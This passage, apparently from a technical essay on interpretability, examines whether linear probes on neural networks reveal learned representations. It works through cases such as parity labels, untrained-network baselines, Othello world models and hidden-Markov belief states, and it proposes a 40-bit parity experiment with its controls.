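If a probe can decode the product but not the triples, a generic layer with biases amplifying the four bits is a poor explanation, and training must have shaped the units in a way that favors the product. If all the parities are equally decodable, the result is ambiguous, because a hidden layer of pattern detectors gives the same probe results as a random one. A network with such a layer computes the parity perfectly, but it combines the patterns into the product only in its readout. Probing the next layer might settle the question.

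Real layers also respond to other inputs, which makes weak signals harder to decode. Suppose each unit's bias and its weights on the four bits have the same Gaussian distribution. Each single bit then accounts for 11% of the unit's mean square, each pair for 1.4%, and each triple and the product of all four for 0.10%. If training has only amplified the bits, decoding should get worse as the degree rises, and the product should do no better than the triples. These shares depend on the biases. Without biases, a ReLU layer contains no triples, and the product's share rises to 0.24%. An experimenter can account for the biases by keeping the trained ones, drawing new random weights with the same covariance as the trained weights, and fitting the same probes to the new layer.

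The same objection can apply within a smaller subspace. A layer that depends only on the sum t of the four bits makes every function of t decodable, such as whether exactly two bits are +1, even if training required only the parity. To show that the network learned the parity in particular, one would also have to compare the parity with those other functions.

*Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi, 2024) reports a similar comparison on a simpler task. Networks with one hidden layer were trained to divide four random clusters of inputs into two pairs, then tested on whether a linear decoder could recover other ways of dividing them. The decoder recovered these untrained divisions well in all the networks. During training, decoding improved in ReLU networks and got worse in networks with tanh units, whose output levels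 off for both large positive and large negative inputs.

ReLU units output zero for inputs below their threshold, so different units specialized in different clusters. Tanh units mostly aligned with the difference between the two trained classes. When Alleman and colleagues made the ReLU level off at high values as well, the networks behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. Training can thus make labels more decodable even when the network wasn't trained on them, depending partly on the nonlinearity.

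Another way to judge whether a label is a distinct variable is to measure how much of the layer's activity it accounts for. Kutluozen and colleagues do this by reversing the usual probe and predicting the activations from the labels. They trained simulated networks of width 1,024 to report two hidden coordinates, and a linear probe recovered the coordinates perfectly whether or not training included weight decay. The coordinates accounted for 99% of the variance in the activations with weight decay and 78% without it. Kutluozen and colleagues caution that this measure understates variables that are rarely active or have low variance.

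In the small networks that Newgas studied, the readout vector for XOR, measured across the groups of units, was about 2.4 times as long as the one for a single input. A probe that penalizes large weights would therefore favor the single input if both fit the training data.

### Decodable is not the same as used

A network can also represent a variable that has no effect on its output. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of these models with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a model trained on an equally large sample of ordinary data.

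Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the two scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. In another experiment, with artificial strings, they inserted the letter c at random into half the strings. The letter was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Models with fewer hidden units kept less of this information.

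Tense and the presence of a letter are much simpler labels than a four-bit parity, which a random layer would not preserve by accident. But a hard label can become decodable without being useful if training amplifies the relevant bits for some other function.

Researchers test whether a network uses a variable by intervening on its activations and observing the output. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a method by Elazar and colleagues that uses a linear probe to find the directions that encode a feature, removes those directions and measures the change in performance.

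Interventions and probes often give different results. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truthfulness probe on the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder to decompose the activations into features, and found that the features most aligned with the probe overlapped by only about 12% with those that mattered most to the model. Removing features in both groups changed up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for features important only to the probe and 1% for random features.

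A network can also use information that probes barely recover. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the objects' positions changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations at those positions, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

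Interventions also need controls. To test whether a network implements a given algorithm, researchers can map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables and swap values between runs. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that if the map can be any nonlinear function, every network matches every algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. In experiments, such maps predicted the effects of the swaps with over 80% accuracy even in randomly initialized networks. As with probes, a positive result is stronger evidence if the map is restricted and the same test fails on an untrained network.

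A negative result can also be misleading. Suppose an experimenter removes the direction that encodes x₁x₂x₃x₄ from a layer in which the four bits are also decodable, and the output stays the same. The network does not need that direction, but it may still need the product, because later nonlinear layers could compute it again from the bits.

### Which labels the argument covers

Even if every step of the argument holds, it applies to a narrow range of labels. Many labels that are hard for random features are also hard to learn by training. For a four-bit parity of 100 uniform bits, all the gradient-descent guarantees described earlier require on the order of a million examples or more. Barak and colleagues note that theorists have used the hardness of parity to prove that other learning problems are hard. If a probe cannot decode such a label, the label may not have been useful for the network's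 training task, or there may have been too little data to learn it. The failure is therefore weak evidence of how well the network represents other things.

The best test labels are hard for random features but relatively easy to learn. One example is the product x₁x₂x₃ in a network trained on the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where the lower terms guide training to the relevant bits. With 100 inputs, a random layer of 4,096 units would explain at most 2.5% of this product's variance. Even so, a successful probe would not show whether training had done more than amplify the three bits.

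Many concepts that interest researchers are easy for random features. In *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark for models of industrial machines, probes on an untrained network identified the type of fault with a score of 0.84, and simple statistics of the raw signal scored 0.83. The trained network did not beat the untrained one by more than noise. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports a similar result for physical and chemical properties of 32,054 molecules. The trained model could generate useful molecules and an untrained copy could not, so training had taught it something, but the probes did not detect what it had learned.

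*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) found both kinds of label in one task. Simple remainders of a number n were decodable from its digits and from an untrained network, and training did not make them more decodable. The leading digit of T(n), a value computed from n, depends on several digits of the input at once. Early in training, it was already more decodable from the network being trained than from a random one, and its decodability kept rising steadily long after the network had learned the task.

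An easy label can still reveal a difference between networks if the experimenter measures how easily a probe learns it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) emphasizes that extracting the same information may require very different amounts of data or different kinds of decoder. Hewitt and Liang describe an earlier experiment by Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman in which probes on untrained language networks tagged parts of speech nearly as well as probes on trained ones when given plenty of training data. With less data, the probes on trained networks did significantly better.

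## Comparing trained and untrained networks on hard labels

The best-known comparison of this kind uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc flips the opposing discs caught in a line between it and another disc of its own color, so a disc can change color many times. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict legal moves from the earlier moves, without showing it a board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

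### Finding the board in a list of moves

Li and colleagues then fitted probes to predict whether each tile was black, white or empty, using the trained network and a copy with random weights. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 73.3% | 79.6% | 6.3 points |
| One hidden layer | 74.6% | 98.3% | 23.7 points |

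Much of the untrained network's score probably comes from distinguishing occupied tiles from empty ones, which is an easy part of the label. A tile is occupied once someone has played there, so a linear function of the move list can separate the two. About 53% of the tiles were empty, so a probe that recognized every empty tile and guessed the color of the rest at random would be right 76.5% of the time, slightly more often than either probe on the untrained network. Color is harder to recover, and the nonlinear probe recovered nearly all of it only from the trained network.

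The only evidence that color is hard is this measured baseline, since no theorem covers Othello boards and random transformers. The baseline may make color look harder than it is, because the nonlinear probe can do some of the computation itself and eight random layers may scramble the move list more than eight trained ones. Fitting the same probe to the raw move list would test this directly.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labeled each Othello disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. With these labels, their linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy on the trained network, compared with 75.0% for black and white. A disc's color is the XOR of its owner and whose turn it is. The Othello network therefore made ownership linearly decodable but not this XOR, whereas XORs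 were linearly decodable in the language model in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*.

Nanda and colleagues report an accuracy of 34% to 37% for the same linear probe on an untrained network, which would make the gap between trained and untrained networks about 63 points. That accuracy is suspiciously low, because always answering "empty" gives about 53%, and choosing each tile's most common state at each point in the game gives 61.8%. Empty tiles are the same under both sets of labels, and Li and colleagues' linear probes reached 73% on an untrained network. A gap of 25 to 40 points is more plausible.

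Even ownership may be partly easy, since the probe was already 90.9% accurate after the first trained layer, and *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds on a network with only one layer. One possible shortcut is to record who placed each disc and ignore later flips. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, which would supply this information.

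Interventions give stronger evidence that the network uses the board. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for a tile to the activations, so that the probe classified the disc as the other player's. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.72 errors without the intervention and 0.10 with it. In the second half of the game, however, the correct moves were often decodable at an earlier layer than the complete board, so the network may also use simpler rules at that stage of the game.

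### A process with XOR built in

Another group of experiments uses hidden Markov models. These are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. An observer who knows the process can calculate the probability of each hidden state from the symbols so far, and this list of probabilities is the belief state. Let η be the current belief state, written as a row, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix of probabilities of emitting symbol x while moving from one state to another. After symbol x, the new belief state is

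ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1),

where 1 is a column of ones, so the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next symbol, then used linear regression to recover the belief states. One of their processes, Random-Random-XOR, emits two random bits, then their XOR, and repeats. It has five hidden states: one for the start of a cycle, two that record the first bit, and two that record the XOR of both bits. An observer must also work out where in the cycle the sequence began, so there are 36 possible belief states.

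The regression failed on each layer alone but succeeded on the activations of all layers together. Distances between the recovered belief states matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between the correct next-symbol predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The activations therefore contained information that was not needed to predict the next symbol.

No theorem shows that this label is hard for an untrained network. The transformer's inputs have at most ten symbols, and so at most 45 pairs of symbols, while its four layers have 256 activations in total. The process can produce only 1,046 different sequences of one to ten symbols. If each sequence is weighted equally, a regression on 256 irrelevant features would explain about a quarter of the label's variance on the sequences used to fit it. An untrained baseline, tested on held-out sequences, is therefore essential.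 Shai and colleagues found that the regression error fell as the transformer's predictions improved, which suggests that training mattered, but they ran their shuffled-label and cross-validation controls on a different process, Mess3.

A failed probe would also have been hard to interpret. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that predicts Random-Random-XOR perfectly without representing the belief states linearly.

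Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, added the missing comparison for three other processes. They fitted belief states to trained and randomly initialized transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network. The errors were high for the randomly initialized networks, which they take as evidence that training creates the geometry. This measured baseline shows that the belief states are hard for random networks to represent, although the processes have no explicit parity rule.

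Work from 2026 has extended the approach, mostly with other controls:

- *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) recovered the belief states of two interacting processes with an R² of at least 0.992 after 50,000 training steps. The fit improved substantially during training.
- *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hid an eight-state variable in ordinary-looking text. The best layer gave an R² of 0.49, and the controls were models with different training.
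- Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six language models sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes reached a peak R² of between 0.83 and 0.99.

Balcells and colleagues also fitted probes to shuffled belief states and got an extremely low R². This rules out overfitting but cannot replace a comparison with an untrained network. Shuffling breaks the link between each input and its label, so the probe would fail on any network, including an untrained one from which the true belief states were easy to decode.

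Another of their controls suggests that part of the high R² has a simpler source. They gave the models sequences in which each symbol depended at most on the one before, and decoded the belief states that the last few symbols would imply under the original process. In three of the four families, the R² was still surprisingly high. But the extra R² for the original sequences tracked the amount theory predicts. Interventions on the belief states also shifted the models' predictions in the expected direction, while inserting a random belief state did not.

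### Labels chosen for their difficulty

No published study appears to have chosen its probe labels because theory shows that random features fail on them. In the closest study, *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen built a dataset of 32-bit inputs with an easy feature and a hard one. The easy feature was a linear function of the first 16 bits, and the hard feature was an XOR-type function of the other 16, uncorrelated with any single bit. The hard feature agreed with the training label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did.

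In one experiment, networks with several hidden layers were trained on 256 examples, and linear probes were fitted to the last hidden layer. The easy feature was decodable even when it was useless for the task, but the hard feature was reliably decodable only when the network relied on it. Nonlinear probes did little better. The networks relied more on the easy feature even when it agreed with the label only 80% of the time. The easy feature was also more decodable than the hard one in untrained networks.

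Hermann and Lampinen established that the labels were hard partly through how they constructed them and partly by measuring a baseline. The construction ensures that a linear probe on the input cannot compute the labels, but a linear probe on a random hidden layer still might.

*A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) combines a lower bound for fixed features with an experiment. The label was the parity of five hidden patterns out of 100, mixed into 500 inputs whose distribution had additional structure. A network with 300 hidden units reached 100% test accuracy, while random features and the tangent kernel failed. The network needed two gradient steps on the hidden weights to succeed. Since the parity was also the training label, this experiment compares only task performance. The digit-sum experiment by Daniely and Malach has the same limitation.

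### A test with 40 random bits

A stronger test would use a label that is provably hard for an untrained layer and is not the network's output. The design below is a proposal, and its limits are calculated from the dimension argument.

The inputs are 40 independent fair bits. The network has two hidden layers of 2,000 ReLU units with biases. The experimenter picks four bits at random, calls them x₁ to x₄, and trains the network on the staircase

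x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄.

The network should learn this staircase much more easily than a pure parity. The probe's label is the product x₁x₂x₃x₄. The experimenter fits a ridge-regression probe to each hidden layer with 20,000 examples, tunes its penalty on another 5,000 and tests it on a further 20,000. There are about 1.1 trillion possible inputs, so the test set will almost never repeat a training example.

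There are 91,390 parities of four bits out of 40, so an untrained layer with 2,000 dimensions can explain at most 2.2% of the product's variance in expectation. If the layer also makes the constant, all 40 single bits and all 780 pairs fully decodable, this limit falls to 1.3%, because those functions use up 821 of the dimensions. A calibrated readout with an R² of 2.2% can be at most 57.4% accurate.

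The same test would prove nothing with only ten input bits. There are 210 parities of four bits out of ten, far fewer than the 2,000 units, so the untrained layer could in theory explain the product completely.

The trained network's output sets a second reference point. Each of the staircase's four terms accounts for a quarter of the staircase's variance, so an accurate output alone explains 25% of the variance of x₁x₂x₃x₄. A probe on the last hidden layer would need an R² well above 25% to show more than that the network had learned its task.

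### Ruling out other explanations

Repeating the experiment with ten random seeds guards against an unusual draw of the weights. An untrained layer has at most an 11% chance of explaining 20% or more of the product's variance, and the chance that two independent layers both do so is at most 1.2%. The trained networks also need several seeds, because learning time varies with the initial weights.

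A width sweep tests whether the untrained layer fails because it has too few features. The expected R² is at most 0.5% with 500 units, 8.8% with 8,000 and 35% with 32,000. The number of examples has to grow too, since a ridge probe fitted to 20,000 examples has an expected R² of at most 22% at any width. If the untrained score rises as width and the number of examples increase, the probe is probably working and the label is hard only at smaller sizes.

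The experimenter should standardize every unit and tune the penalty separately for each network, over several powers of ten, so that differences in activation scale do not look like an effect of training. Another baseline is a copy of the trained network with its weights shuffled, which preserves their overall distribution.

A linear probe on the 40 raw bits should have an R² of about zero. A clearly higher score would mean that the bits are not independent and fair, or that information about the label has leaked into the inputs.

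Parities of four irrelevant bits serve as control labels. The 36 irrelevant bits have 58,905 such parities, and any layer of 2,000 units can explain at most 3.4% of their variance on average, even after training. Testing a few hundred at random is enough to estimate this average well. An average far above 3.4% would point to an error in the data or the code.

Probing for all 15 nonconstant parities of the four relevant bits addresses the objection that training only amplified those bits. A staircase target complicates this comparison because the network must also output the lower-order terms x₁, x₁x₂ and x₁x₂x₃. The most useful comparisons are therefore with parities that are not in the target, such as x₂x₃x₄ and x₁x₃x₄.

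An intervention tests whether the network uses the product. The experimenter subtracts the average activations for inputs with product −1 from the average for inputs with product +1. Shifting the activations along this difference should reverse the sign of the product they encode. If later layers use the product as a separate variable, the output should change by 2, because the last term of the staircase changes sign and the other three stay the same. The controls are shifts of equal length in random directions and along the corresponding difference for an irrelevant parity.

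This intervention is informative only in the first hidden layer. The network's readout from the second hidden layer is linear, so the shift there changes the output by exactly twice the output's coefficient of x₁x₂x₃x₄. For an accurate network, this change is 2 whether or not the layer contains a distinct variable for the product.

### How to read the results

The table lists the main patterns that the experiment could produce.

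| Untrained score | Trained score | Additional result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | High | Parities outside the target are much less decodable | Training favored the product over other functions of the same bits |
| Near zero | High | All 15 parities are about equally decodable | Training amplified the four bits or built detectors for their patterns |
| Near zero | High | Parities of irrelevant bits are also decodable | The data or the probe is probably faulty |
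| Near zero | About 25% in the last layer | The network predicts the staircase well | The network's output alone can explain the probe's score |
| Near zero | Near zero | The network has not learned the staircase | Training failed, so the probe does not test how a successful network represents the product |
| High | High | None needed | The label is not hard at this width, sample size and input distribution |
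| High | Lower | The label is irrelevant to the task | Training suppressed information that random features already provided |

In *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2025), linear probes on networks with hidden layers of 128 units were perfectly accurate before training and after every pass through the data. The inputs had only 16 dimensions and two classes, so the probes could not detect any effect of training.

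Training can also fail on a hard label. *Learning Halfspaces and Neural Networks with Random Initialization* (2015) used 50,000 examples of a parity of five bits out of 50, with 10% of the labels wrong. A two-layer network trained by backpropagation did no better than guessing, although another algorithm learned the parity with fewer than 50 hidden units. A probe for the parity would probably have failed on the backpropagation-trained network, but the network's poor task accuracy already showed that training had failed.

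A trained network can also score below an untrained one. Hermann and Lampinen trained image networks to classify objects by shape, texture or color. All three features were decodable above chance before training, and color was perfectly decodable from some layers. Training on one feature often made the other two less decodable. In the 40-bit test, the untrained score for the four-bit product should already be close to zero, so such a drop would be visible only for easier labels, such as single bits and pairs.
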